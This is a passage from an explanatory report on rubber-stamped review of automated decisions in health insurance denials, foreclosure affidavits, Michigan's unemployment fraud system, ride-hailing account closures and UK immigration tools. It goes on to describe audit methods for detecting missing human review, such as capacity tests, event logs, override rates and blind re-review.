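KFF suggests that Medicare Advantage insurers may also reverse denials to protect their plans' star ratings, Medicare's public measure of quality. If an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and a loss there can lower the plan's rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to give in to those it receives. Some reversals would then be concessions, whatever the merits of the case. The lower overturn rate for long-term acute care hospitals does not rule this out, because insurers have more reason to keep fighting over those stays, which cost traditional Medicare an average of $43,000.

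Insurers already have most of the data that could distinguish these explanations. Yaver told Connole that insurers should have to state a reason for each reversal, so that regulators could see whether the denial was wrong from the start or whether a billing code or the patient's condition had changed. This would help, but insurers would be explaining their own mistakes and might be tempted to attribute every reversal to new documents.

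A regulator could check those explanations by comparing the documents the insurer had when it issued the denial with those it had when it reversed it. If the appeal added no documents, the insurer either got the first decision wrong or gave in to a weak appeal, and an outside expert could judge which by reading the file. If the appeal added a document, the regulator would need to check whether it contained the fact that changed the decision, as Ben's therapy notes would but a second copy of his insurance card would not.

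Comparing requests from the same hospital across insurers would also help. If the hospital's paperwork is the problem, its patients should have similar trouble with every insurer that asks for the same documents. LeadingAge reports that HHS OIG plans an in-depth review of a sample of case files. That review could answer some of these questions. CMS has neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation that it find out what is causing the reversals.

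### What a reversal cannot say about the review

Even a perfect record of errors would not show whether anyone had read the files. A doctor can misjudge a file after reading it or be right without opening it, as Dr. Lin was with Ana's denial. If Ana appealed, a careful reviewer would uphold the denial, and the insurer's overturn rate would fall slightly.

Suppose two insurers each issue 1,000 denials. At the first, doctors sign the software's denials without reading the files, and 50 are wrong. At the second, doctors read every file but handle more difficult cases, and 150 are wrong. If patients appeal a random 20% of denials at each insurer and all the wrong ones they appeal are reversed, the overturn rate will be about 5% at the first and 15% at the second. A regulator who used overturn rates to find insurers that skip review would therefore investigate the second, even though its doctors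 read every file.

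## The same gap in foreclosure, public benefits, immigration and platform work

In 2010, American courts learned that employees of mortgage companies had been swearing to the contents of foreclosure files they had not read. The companies used ordinary record-keeping software, and most of the borrowers had probably missed payments. But as when Dr. Lin signs Ana's denial, a computer supplied the facts and a person signed a document that was supposed to show someone had checked them. Similar gaps have appeared in unemployment benefits, ride-hailing and immigration enforcement.

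### Foreclosure affidavits

In about half of American states, a lender must sue to take a home from a borrower who has stopped paying. The lender can often win without a trial by filing an *affidavit*, a sworn written statement of what the borrower owes. The employee who signs it must have personal knowledge of the facts, usually from reviewing the company's records, and must sign in front of a notary.

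After the housing crash, mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments for lenders, had far more foreclosures than they could review individually. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed up to about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute. When questioned in a Maine case in June 2010, he said he checked the amounts owed but not the rest of the affidavit, and did not sign in front of a notary. This practice became known as *robo-signing*. GMAC halted evictions in 23 states that September, and other large servicers soon suspended foreclosures.

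A homeowner's lawyer could expose the lack of review with a few questions because the affidavit stated what the signer had done. If Stephan had not examined the records, his statement was false even if every number in it was right. A medical director who signs a denial usually makes no such statement, so the signature is harder to prove false.

The servicers said the mistakes were mostly in the paperwork and the borrowers were behind on their loans. That was probably true of most borrowers, just as Ana's denial was correct. But some servicers had charged improper fees or foreclosed on people who were entitled to a loan modification, and employees who signed affidavits without reading them could not catch those errors. In 2012, the five largest servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement included rules on preparing affidavits.

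### The Independent Foreclosure Review

In 2011 and 2012, federal bank regulators also required 16 servicers to hire consultants to review foreclosure files case by case for errors, and to compensate harmed borrowers. More than 4 million borrowers were eligible.

The regulators abandoned the review for 11 of the servicers in January 2013, and later for all but one. The servicers would instead pay $3.9 billion in cash to about 4.4 million borrowers and provide $6 billion in other help, such as loan modifications, according to *Foreclosure Review* (2014) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

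The cash payments, meant to remedy the lack of individual review, averaged about $890 per borrower. They ranged from $300 to $125,000, based on a few facts in a database, such as how far the foreclosure had gone and whether the borrower had asked for a modification. For most borrowers, nobody established whether the servicer had made a mistake.

For a 2013 report on the Independent Foreclosure Review, GAO examined the consultants' sampling plans and interviewed the people involved. Mondaq's *GAO releases report on Independent Foreclosure Review* explains that GAO found the complexity of the reviews and the limits of the regulators' guidance and monitoring might have kept the regulators from achieving their goals. American Banker's *Five Takeaways from GAO's Tough Criticism of Independent Foreclosure Reviews*, based on a draft of the report, called the process "disorganized, ineffective and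 inconsistent."

In 2014, GAO tested the assumptions behind the settlement's $3.9 billion and found the amount generally within a reasonable range. A Wall Street Journal article quoted in Better Markets' *GAO* (2014) emphasized another result of GAO's work, that finishing the reviews could have paid borrowers another $1.5 billion. Both can be true, since the regulators had to estimate the harm from incomplete reviews and different assumptions give different totals. But even a reasonable total can be badly distributed. A borrower who lost her home through a servicer's error may have received far too little, while a borrower whose foreclosure was proper received a check.

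The reviewers' independence was also in doubt. The servicers chose and paid the consultants, and many lawmakers objected that some of these firms had worked for the same banks before.

The episode shows how expensive and slow it can be to reconstruct assessments that should have happened years earlier, particularly when the regulators have not settled in advance what counts as an error. It doesn't show that case-by-case review is impossible on a large scale.

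### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan did re-examine tens of thousands of decisions. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to look for fraud in unemployment claims. Under Michigan law, fraud requires an intentional false statement or concealment, so someone has to consider why the claimant gave the wrong information.

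MiDAS compared claimants' information with employers' records. If it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped checking. Lawsuits later alleged that the system could treat a failure to answer within ten days as grounds for finding fraud. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes another allegation, that the system accepted an employer's statement that a worker had quit when the worker had been laid off.

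Many of the false discrepancies came from averaging. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but benefits depended on weekly earnings. Suppose a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and truthfully reported no earnings for the other eight. Spread over 13 weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden a job while collecting benefits. A pay stub or a call to the employer would have resolved the discrepancy. In a partial count from May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of reversals to this use of quarterly wages.

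The state demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of four times the amount, so a person accused of wrongly collecting $1,000 owed $5,000 before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

Lawyers for unemployed workers noticed the problem when fraud cases suddenly increased. Michigan Public (2015) reported that one claimant, Patterson, used $2,000 he had set aside for taxes to hire a lawyer and contest the accusation. An administrative judge found no evidence of fraud. Steve Gray, who directed a legal aid project for unemployed workers, called such cases "robo-fraud." In August 2015, the agency stopped letting the computer determine fraud on its own.

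### What Michigan's re-examination found

The Associated Press (2017) reported the first results of the state's review. Of about 53,600 cases, the state had reviewed 22,427 that MiDAS had decided automatically, and 93% of the fraud findings in those cases were wrong. The 93% figure is still the most often quoted.

The final results, in August 2017, covered more people. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that the agency had reviewed over 62,000 cases and reversed about 44,000. According to a later breakdown, software alone had decided 40,195 cases, 85% of them wrongly. Subtracting these from the totals gives approximate figures for the cases with some staff involvement.

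| How the state had decided the case | Cases re-examined | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Software with some staff involvement | about 22,000 | about 9,800 | about 45% |
| Total | more than 62,000 | about 44,000 | about 70% |

Fraud findings made with staff involvement had a much lower error rate, though nearly half were still found to be wrong on review. It is hard to say how much the staff helped, because the state did not assign cases to them at random. A case may have reached a person because the claimant had answered the questionnaire, which would also have made a correct decision more likely. The agency's description, "some level of staff involvement", could cover anything from a full investigation to a few keystrokes.

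A reversal also doesn't mean the claimant was entitled to every dollar. The state may have found that they received too much by mistake but had not lied about it.

According to WKAR, the re-examined cases belonged to people who had not appealed, a group that insurers' overturn rates leave out. Of these people, 70% had a good case. That figure can't be applied to health insurance, where the errors have different causes, but it shows that people who accept a decision can still have good reason to complain.

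### Refunds and lawsuits

The state said it would refund more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). People who had lost a home or gone bankrupt in the meantime sought more than a refund. In a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, claimants argued that the state had taken their property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond.

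Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could sue the state for damages over this kind of violation of the state constitution. The state then agreed to pay $20 million. The University of Michigan (2024) reports that the plaintiffs, after waiting nearly nine years, would get back more than the agency had falsely claimed they owed.

### Uber and Ola in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal

Drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, used data protection law to find out how the companies made decisions about them. Both companies had their European data operations in the Netherlands, so drivers from Britain and Portugal sued in Amsterdam. Under the GDPR, a person subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects can ask for meaningful information about its logic. The drivers' right to this information depended partly on whether a human had really taken part in the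 decisions.

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers after its systems flagged possible fraud. It said specially trained employees had reviewed the cases first. In 2021, a lower court accepted this explanation and held that the decisions were not solely automated.

On April 4, 2023, the Court of Appeal disagreed about most of the drivers, ruling that Uber had not shown that its reviews were meaningful. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and there was no sign that they had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) describes the reviews as "only a symbolic act". The court did not find that Uber had invented the reviews, and Uber later emphasized that the court had confirmed its staff carried them out.

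This is close to the distinction between a sign-off and an individual case review. The court asked whether the employee had the competence and authority to change the result, and whether they had any information that could have changed it. A conversation with the driver matters because it can provide such information. An employee who sees only the data that triggered the fraud alert has little basis for disagreeing with it.

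*Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, notes that the court found Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers, while the fourth had not provided enough evidence of the same violation. A company can therefore lose some cases and win others even though it describes a single process for all of them.

In the parallel case against Ola, the drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how Ola assigned rides, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023). The appeal court found that these also involved automated decisions. The drivers had already won part of the case in 2021, and their lawyer, Anton Ekker, said then that to his knowledge no court had previously found workers subject to automated decision-making, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021).

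The drivers won information from the companies, but the judgments did not give them their jobs back. The court also held that a company can't use trade secrets to withhold what a driver needs to understand a decision. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that it had not done what the judgment required and owed €584,000 in penalties.

### The Home Office's enforcement tool

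The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should do next in individual migrants' cases. Much of what is publicly known about the tool comes from Privacy International, a campaign group that spent a year filing freedom of information requests and eventually complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator.

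The ICO quotes the Home Office's explanation of the tool in a 2024 decision on one such request. IPIC applies "business rules" that include or exclude cases meeting certain conditions and produce a recommendation for the next action to consider. The Home Office says this saves staff from searching for the next case and leaves them more time for casework. Sorting a backlog this way is reasonable in itself, and a rule that finds people whose documents have expired might be more consistent than an official choosing files by hand.

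Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. A rejected recommendation can also be changed for longer than an accepted one. Training materials mention recommendations about deportation, bail conditions and the scheme that lets EU citizens stay in the UK after Brexit.

Asking officials to explain rejections is sensible because the explanations can reveal faults in the rules. But an official with a backlog can save time by agreeing, as Dr. Lin can when a drafted denial needs only one click.

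Privacy International infers from these documents that officials may rubber-stamp recommendations, but it has not shown that they do. That would take figures on how often officials accept recommendations, how long they spend on each, and how often the accepted ones are wrong, and none of these are public. The Home Office has also refused to say exactly which decisions the tool covers because it believes migrants would use the information to game the system. Privacy International replies that a list of decisions would not reveal how the tool reaches its recommendations.

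On August 18, 2025, Privacy International filed a formal complaint about IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses to review electronic monitoring (*Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, 2025). Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office could face a ban on using the algorithms unlawfully. The ICO does not appear to have published a ruling since.

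The Open Rights Group, another campaign organization, also discusses IPIC in a critical report on AI in immigration. The Home Office responded that AI does not replace human decisions and that trained specialists decide asylum claims, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*. Like the insurers' statement that AI never denies care, that response leaves open how much a person considers before agreeing with the software.

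### Who has to contest the decision

In health insurance and in all four cases here, an organization handled many decisions at once, and accepting what the computer supplied was quicker than checking it. The organization also held most of the evidence about what its staff had done. The cases differ in what happens to a person who does nothing.

| Decision | Who has to act to stop or reverse it | What happens if they do nothing |
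|---|---|---|
| Insurance denial | The patient, often with a doctor's help | The insurer does not pay |
| Foreclosure in court | The lender has to sue, but the borrower has to respond | The lender usually wins on its affidavit |
| MiDAS fraud finding | The claimant | The state collects the benefits and the penalty |
| Closed Uber account | The driver | The driver loses that source of income |
| IPIC recommendation | An official, since the migrant may not know about it | The recommended action may go ahead |

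Foreclosure had the best formal protection, because the lender had to present its evidence to a judge before it could take the house. But requiring an organization to prove its case helps only if someone examines the proof, and many borrowers did not respond, so often nobody questioned the affidavit.

A patient with a denied claim is in some ways better placed than a claimant accused by MiDAS. She receives a letter that says how to appeal, and her doctor or hospital may help because they want to be paid. The unemployed claimant had just lost his income, could owe several times the sum in dispute, and had nobody else with a financial interest in his case. The migrant may be worst off, because the Home Office doesn't tell people that IPIC has processed their data. Even a successful appeal against the final decision might not reveal that an official had accepted a recommendation without reading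 it.

Unlike American patients, the drivers could demand information about the process itself, and when Uber said humans had reviewed their cases, the court expected Uber to show what those humans had done. Three of the patients who sued Cigna lost their claims about PxDx because they had no evidence to contradict Cigna's account of which system had issued their denials.

Michigan did the most to relieve people of the burden of appealing. After years of pressure from lawyers and a member of Congress, the state re-examined the cases of people who had never appealed and reversed the wrong findings one by one. The foreclosure regulators had earlier attempted a similar review for a much larger group but abandoned it.

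## Finding missing review in logs, letters and staffing figures

Michigan knew which fraud findings its software had made alone, so it knew where to look for errors. A signed medical denial doesn't show whether the doctor reviewed the case, but it can help an auditor to check how many denials the doctor signed, which documents the doctor opened before signing, and how often the doctor disagreed with the software.

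### The capacity test

The cheapest check is the capacity test, a comparison of decisions signed with time available. It has four steps:

1. Count the decisions the reviewer signed in a given period (*N*).
2. Estimate the hours the reviewer had for them (*H*).
3. Divide to find the most time each decision could have received on average, which is 3,600 × *H* ÷ *N* seconds.
4. Compare the result with the least time a competent review needs.

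If the average is too short, the reviewer cannot have assessed every case, whatever the files contain.

The Cigna director who signed Nick van Terheyden's denial rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, according to the scorecard that ProPublica obtained. In eight 40-hour weeks, the director could have spent an average of at most 9.5 seconds on each denial. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about 10,000 hours, the work of more than 30 full-time doctors over the same period.

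This calculation does not use the disputed average of 1.2 seconds, but the 320 hours are an assumption, so an auditor should check whether the result holds under assumptions that favor the insurer.

| The director's working time | Hours in two months | Most time per denial |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours a week | 320 | 9.5 seconds |
| 12 hours a day, every day | 708 | 21 seconds |
| Day and night without a break | 1,416 | 42 seconds |

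This director could not realistically have opened and read a medical record for each denial. Cigna says its directors looked at the service, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and some other details, but at thirty seconds a claim, this would have taken the director about 1,000 hours, or 17 hours a day including weekends. Glancing at each claim for a few seconds would have fit into normal working hours.

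Cigna could answer that a director can consider identical claims together. The 121,000 claims would make 2,420 groups of fifty, with almost eight minutes for each group. That is long enough to apply a policy carefully to one pair of codes, but not to consider the circumstances of fifty patients.

Cigna did not explain to the journalists what the spreadsheet counted. If it counted each billed service separately, and the average claim contained three, the director would have had nearly 29 seconds per claim.

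Passing the test proves much less than failing it. The four minutes per case at EviCore might be enough for many requests, but a reviewer could have spent them without opening a file. A monthly average can also hide an afternoon on which a doctor signed a thousand denials. An insurer could make its figures look better by counting doctors who spend most of their time on other work, so an auditor needs schedules or payroll records showing the hours each doctor spent on reviews, not just a list of licensed doctors.

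The same arithmetic can show how many doctors a proper review would require. Medicare Advantage insurers denied about 7.7% of nearly 53 million requests in 2024, or roughly 4 million. Spending five minutes on each would take about 340,000 hours, or a year's work for 170 doctors. The real number would be higher because doctors also review requests they approve, and some cases take much longer. But even a thousand doctors would not be many for insurers that together have more than 30 million members. Individual review therefore looks affordable for these denials, though it is harder to say the same for denials of Cigna's cheap blood tests.

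### What to look for in an event log

An event log records what each user did in a software system and when. Federal security rules require insurers to record activity in systems that hold patients' electronic health information. Many insurers therefore probably have part of what an auditor needs, although the rules do not require the specific fields below.

| Field | Use in an audit |
|---|---|
| Case number and reviewer | Count the decisions each doctor signed |
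| Time the case appeared on the screen | Measure how long the doctor had it open |
| Documents opened and pages displayed, with times | See whether the doctor opened the notes before signing |
| Time of signature and batch number | Find decisions signed together |
| Software's recommendation and doctor's decision | Count disagreements |
| Versions of the data, rules and summary on the screen | Reconstruct what the doctor could have known |

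The versions in the last row are easy to neglect. Knight writes in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* that most health plans can produce a log entry showing that someone looked at a decision, but far fewer can show the exact data, rules and recommendation that existed at the time. CureIS Healthcare, a software vendor, produced the article, and Knight cites no survey to support the claim. Still, missing versions can mislead an auditor. Suppose Ben's therapy notes reach the insurer a week after Dr. Lin denies his scan. An auditor who opens the file in June will find the notes and may conclude that Dr. Lin ignored them, although she did not have them when she made the decision.

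A record of the reviewer's screen could also settle disputes about what the reviewer saw. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims PxDx sent for denial lacked basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

### Five decisions in one log

Suppose this is Dr. Lin's log for a quarter of an hour. The software drafted a denial in all five cases.

| Case | On screen | Notes opened | Notes closed | Signed | Decision |
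|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:05 | 10:00:40 | 10:05:10 | 10:06:02 | Approve |
| 2 | 10:06:10 | Never | | 10:13:50 | Deny |
| 3 (Ana) | 10:13:55 | Never | | 10:14:03 | Deny |
| 4 (Ben) | 10:13:55 | Never | | 10:14:03 | Deny |
| 5 | 10:14:10 | 10:16:30 | 10:16:34 | 10:14:25 | Deny |

A capacity test would not raise much suspicion, because five decisions in just over 14 minutes average almost three minutes each. Yet Dr. Lin signed four of the five without first opening the notes.

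Case 1 has the best evidence of a review. Dr. Lin had the notes open for four and a half minutes and then rejected the software's draft. She could have left the notes on the screen while doing something else, but that is less likely because she rejected the draft.

In case 2, Dr. Lin had the case on the screen for more than seven minutes and opened nothing. She may have been getting coffee, or she may have been on the phone with the patient's doctor, learning more than she would have from the notes. Phone records could help settle this. A long time on screen is also easy to fake, because a reviewer can leave a case open, and an insurer can program a minimum wait before the "sign" button works. Comparing the time with the length of the file and the pages displayed is more informative. If the therapy notes are on page 60 and the log shows that Dr. Lin never went past page 3, she did not read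 them there.

Ana's and Ben's denials have the same signature time, to the second. One former Cigna doctor described submitting fifty denials in ten seconds, which would produce a similar burst in a real log. But some systems record the time when they send out a group of decisions, which may be hours after the doctor made them. A doctor may also read ten files carefully and submit the decisions together. An auditor can check for earlier review by looking for notes opened that day before the decisions were signed. There are none in Ana's and Ben's cases. An insurer could disguise a burst by having its software release one signature every ninety seconds, but perfectly regular intervals, with no pauses for difficult cases or breaks, would also be suspicious.

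In case 5, Dr. Lin opened the notes two minutes after signing and closed them four seconds later. She might have wanted to check something, or to make the record look complete. The auditor needs the times because an entry reading only "notes opened: yes" would not show that she signed first. Checking whether a reviewer opened the file before signing is probably the most useful log test, but reviewers who know about it can easily defeat it by opening every file for a few seconds. An unopened file also doesn't prove that the doctor skipped the review, since the screen may already have displayed the relevant pages or the doctor may have read a paper copy.

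The log shows what Dr. Lin did, but someone still has to read the notes to find out whether the decisions were right.

### Letters with the same wording

Van Terheyden's denial letter was vague, which first made him suspect that nobody had considered his case. An auditor with thousands of letters can test that suspicion more systematically.

The auditor needs the text of each letter, the reviewer's written reasons, the reason code and any template the insurer used. After removing the template text, the auditor can measure how much of the remaining text two letters share. One simple measure is the number of distinct five-word sequences that appear in both letters, divided by the number that appear in either. If each letter has 40 such sequences and 36 appear in both, the similarity is 36 ÷ 44, or 82%.

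High similarity between letters suggests that the reasons did not come from the individual files. But it can also be proper, because patients with the same problem should get the same explanation, and lawyers and regulators often prefer standard wording.

Generative AI also makes this test easy to defeat, since a program can word each letter differently and add the patient's age and diagnosis. Varied wording is therefore no longer much evidence that someone reviewed each case, though identical wording may still be a reason to investigate. A better test is whether the letter mentions a relevant fact that appears only in the clinical notes. Even then, the fact may come from an AI summary that the doctor signed without checking.

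### Decisions that follow the software too closely

For forecasts like naviHealth's, the auditor needs the predicted date, the date coverage ended, the date of each review and the patient's condition on that day. If coverage ends on the predicted day unusually often, the forecast may have influenced the decisions.

It is hard to know how often coverage would end on the predicted day if the forecast had no influence on decisions. Suppose this happens for 250 of 1,000 patients. An auditor could run the same tool on past records of similar patients in traditional Medicare, whose care was not managed with the forecast. If only 60 of every 1,000 left on the predicted day, accuracy alone would not explain the 250. The comparison is imperfect because nursing homes in traditional Medicare have their own financial reasons to keep patients longer. The auditor should also check the days around the predicted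 date, since an insurer could avoid an obvious peak by ending coverage a day or two earlier or later. A target for the average across all patients, like naviHealth's, might influence decisions without producing any peak.

A reviewer who never disagrees with the software is another warning sign. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes comparing how often reviewers override a machine with how often the machine is known to be wrong. In his view, someone who never overrides a machine that makes errors is not reviewing its work. His conceptual paper is about software security and reports no experiment, but the idea applies to drafted denials.

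A reviewer can also agree with every draft by chance. If a share *e* of the drafts is wrong and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those, the chance of no disagreements in *n* cases is (1 − *ec*)ⁿ. The table assumes that 1% of drafts are wrong and that the reviewer catches a third of them, about the share that doctors caught in the patient-message experiment. The table leaves out cases where the reviewer disagrees with a correct draft.

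| Drafts reviewed | Disagreements expected | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.7 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 4% |
| 5,000 | 17 | Less than one in ten million |

A run of 200 agreements with the software is almost no evidence of whether a reviewer is checking cases, but a run of 5,000 is hard to explain if the reviewer is checking them. An auditor needs the recommendation and final decision for every case, including approvals, and a separate estimate of the software's error rate. Outsiders have neither the case records nor the error estimate for PxDx.

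Because random overrides would pass this test, the auditor would also have to check whether the overridden drafts were actually wrong.

### Why an empty review can pass an audit

Accreditation and compliance audits mostly look for failures other than missing review, such as late letters, which can delay treatment, and unqualified reviewers, who may not understand the case. Auditors can detect these problems well by checking signatures, licenses and dates, and two auditors who check the same file will usually agree.

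NCQA's surveyors normally begin with eight denial files and stop if all eight meet a requirement. If any file fails, they examine up to thirty. When the requirement is evidence that an appropriate professional reviewed the denial, eight files with valid signatures can pass even if the professional who signed them never read them.

NCQA's newer standards on "information integrity" come closer to addressing the problem. They call for insurers to guard against falsified dates and documents that staff create without doing the required work, which seems to include a denial signed without a review. But insurers do much of this checking themselves, and an insurer that looks only at the finished document will not find out whether staff did the work.

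CMS already collects a table of dates and times for the decisions it audits. If the table also recorded when the reviewer first opened the clinical notes and when the reviewer signed, CMS could check every decision in it for unopened notes and signatures made in quick succession. It could then choose files for its clinical accuracy check from the suspicious ones.

### The figures insurers now publish

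Since 2026, a federal rule has required many insurers to publish prior authorization figures every year. The first set, covering 2025, was due by March 31, 2026. The rule applies to Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and plans on HealthCare.gov. It does not cover prescription drugs or ordinary employer plans.

Insurers must list the services that require approval and publish:

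- the percentages of standard and urgent requests they approved and denied
- the percentage of standard requests they approved after an appeal
- the percentage they approved after extending the deadline
- the average and median time between a request and a decision, separately for standard and urgent requests

None of these figures measures the review itself. The time to a decision could easily mislead because it includes the days a request spends waiting. If Ana's request waits six days and Dr. Lin then signs the denial in eight seconds, the insurer reports six days. Hiring more doctors to read the notes might shorten that time by reducing the queue or lengthen it because each review takes longer, so a regulator could learn little from a change in the figure.

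A capacity test requires the number of denials, the number of doctors who signed them and the hours those doctors had available, so the percentages are not enough for this either. An insurer could publish all three figures without revealing anything about a patient.

### Who can get the records

Regulators have the broadest access. CMS can demand records from Medicare Advantage insurers, and state insurance departments can do the same in *market conduct examinations*, which check how insurers treat their customers. The U.S. Department of Labor investigates plans that employers fund themselves.

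State law can give examiners a reason to check more than signatures. California's regulations require a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims. Former state insurance commissioner Dave Jones told ProPublica that reviews lasting only seconds were hard to reconcile with that requirement and warranted an investigation. But regulators do not always know which records to ask for. Cigna had used PxDx for more than a decade when a reporter described it to Maryland's insurance regulator.

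The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the states' chief insurance regulators, has been developing questions that could help, called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement in the August 2026 draft (NAIC, 2026). Twelve states began testing it in March, some during examinations they had already planned and others as a separate questionnaire.

The Supplement has four optional parts. In the first, an insurer counts its AI systems and models in each business area, including utilization review and prior authorization. The other parts cover how the insurer oversees its AI, how its high-risk models work and what data they use. For systems that affect consumers, the August draft includes questions about whether there is a human in the loop, whether transaction volume is high, how the insurer finds and corrects errors, and whether it reduced staff when it introduced the system.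 The questions about volume and staff come close to a capacity test, but they call for a description and do not explicitly request the numbers.

According to a summary of changes to NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, examiners also ask for an inventory of models, and insurers that complete the checklist must cite the document and page that support their answers. That should make it easier to catch an insurer whose staff do less than its policies require.

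At a meeting of the regulators in August, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a company that rates insurers' financial strength, said that insurers most consistently answer questions about AI oversight by saying that a human is in the loop. He had learned this mostly from conversations and had not seen much documentation. He suggested that an insurer should be able to show an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. This is a reasonable minimum, because an insurer without a single example would have a serious problem. But an insurer could easily find one among 100,000 decisions, and that example would not show whether anyone had reviewed the rest.

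A later draft, version 7.0, calls for better evidence. According to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), the draft directs regulators to consider whether reviewers have real authority to change a decision and are qualified to evaluate the tool, and whether measures such as override rates show that the review works. The draft also pairs questions with requests for supporting documents. An override rate will still be hard to interpret unless the regulator knows how often the software is wrong.

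Version 7.0 also lets regulators exclude rule-based systems and fixed formulas from the questions. According to Legal 500, this is because regulators already see enough of such models in *rate filings*, the documents in which insurers justify their prices. That makes sense for a formula that sets premiums, but much less for PxDx, which is also a fixed list, because a rate filing would not normally explain how a doctor signs PxDx denials. The exclusion is optional, and under the draft the type of model is only one factor in deciding whether to investigate further, but a regulator who excluded all simple systems would miss PxDx. The working group planned to present the draft for adoption at NAIC's meeting in Texas in mid-November.

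The public has learned little about individual insurers from the pilot so far. States can make participation mandatory and use their examination powers to keep the answers confidential, according to Mondaq's *What To Do If You Receive An NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*. Confidentiality may encourage insurers to answer candidly, but it prevents patients and researchers from checking regulators' conclusions.

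Lawsuits have revealed more about what reviewers do. Jay Ken Iinuma at Aetna and Jeffrey Stephan at GMAC Mortgage both described their work under oath when questioned by lawyers. The suits over PxDx may reveal more. The patients' lawyers gave Cigna a list of 23 topics for its official representatives to address, according to a filing in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. The filing does not list the documents Cigna has produced, so it is unclear whether they include logs of what the directors opened. Discovery is also slow, and lawyers were still questioning witnesses more than three years after the patients sued.

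Journalists can't compel anyone to hand over records, but they can publish what insiders show them. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum drew on Cigna's own monthly scorecard for their reporting, which Cigna called "biased and incomplete". An insurer that compiles such scorecards already has one of the two numbers a regulator needs for a capacity test.

Patients can ask for their own files, and ProPublica offers a free tool to help them write the request. Under federal rules for employer plans, a patient whose claim was denied can get free copies of documents relevant to the claim, including those the plan generated while deciding it. It is unclear whether an insurer would have to include the event log. If it did, Ben could find out whether Dr. Lin had opened his notes before she signed, but he would need other patients' records to learn how often she did so.

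## Testing whether a reviewer's decision depends on the facts

An insurer that knows what auditors look for can change its logs and letters without changing how its doctors work, so auditors can also test the decisions themselves. In a *re-review*, independent experts decide a sample of the cases again without seeing the first decision. A *planted case* is a test case with a known right answer, which an auditor gives a reviewer to see whether they catch an error. With *paired cases*, reviewers decide two versions of the same case that differ in one decisive fact.

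### Deciding a random sample again

A good re-review would have five steps:

1. Draw cases at random from everything the reviewers decided in a given period, approvals as well as denials.
2. Give experts in the relevant field each file as it stood when the reviewer signed, without the software's draft, the decision or the letter.
3. Have two experts decide each case separately, under the rules that applied to the reviewer.
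4. Count a decision as wrong only if both experts reach the opposite result.
5. Calculate the share of wrong decisions and its margin of error.

Hiding the draft matters because an expert can anchor on it just as Dr. Lin can. Ghanem makes the same point about software security, where someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it. The sample should include approvals because if experts know that every file is a denial, they know what the first reviewer decided.

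The best model so far is the 2022 study of Medicare Advantage denials by HHS OIG. It started with all 282,830 denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. The investigators grouped these by type and by the insurer's volume of denials, then randomly drew 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials from the groups. Removing duplicates and other unsuitable cases left 430.

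Specialists in medical billing checked every case against the rules the insurer had cited. In 162 cases, the answer also depended on medical necessity, so a physician from a suitable specialty read the records. If that physician thought the care was necessary or wanted advice, three physicians discussed the case. The case could count against the insurer only if they agreed that the care was necessary.

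Of the refused prior authorizations, 13.3% met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). The share for refused payments was 18.1%, and most of those wrong refusals happened because staff had overlooked something or the insurer had programmed its system incorrectly. Insurers had reversed only about a fifth of the wrongly refused prior authorizations within three months, so appeals had not corrected most of these errors.

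The study was not blind. The experts knew that every case was a denial, and the billing specialists read the insurer's reasons. The true share may also be higher than 13.3%, because the panel could overrule a physician who sided with the patient but did not review cases in which the physician sided with the insurer and had no doubts.

However, some of these denials may not have been the reviewer's fault. One insurer refused a lower-back scan for a 91-year-old because the patient had not completed six weeks of treatment. The physicians found the scan necessary. The insurer's criteria required the six weeks, although Medicare's own rule does not, so a reviewer could have read every page and still denied the request. HHS OIG could not tell whether CMS would have accepted some of these stricter criteria.

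In a more revealing denial, an insurer rejected a Botox treatment, saying it lacked information about the patient's earlier use of the drug, although it already had those records. An auditor who wants to find unread files should count errors like this separately from disputes over the rules.

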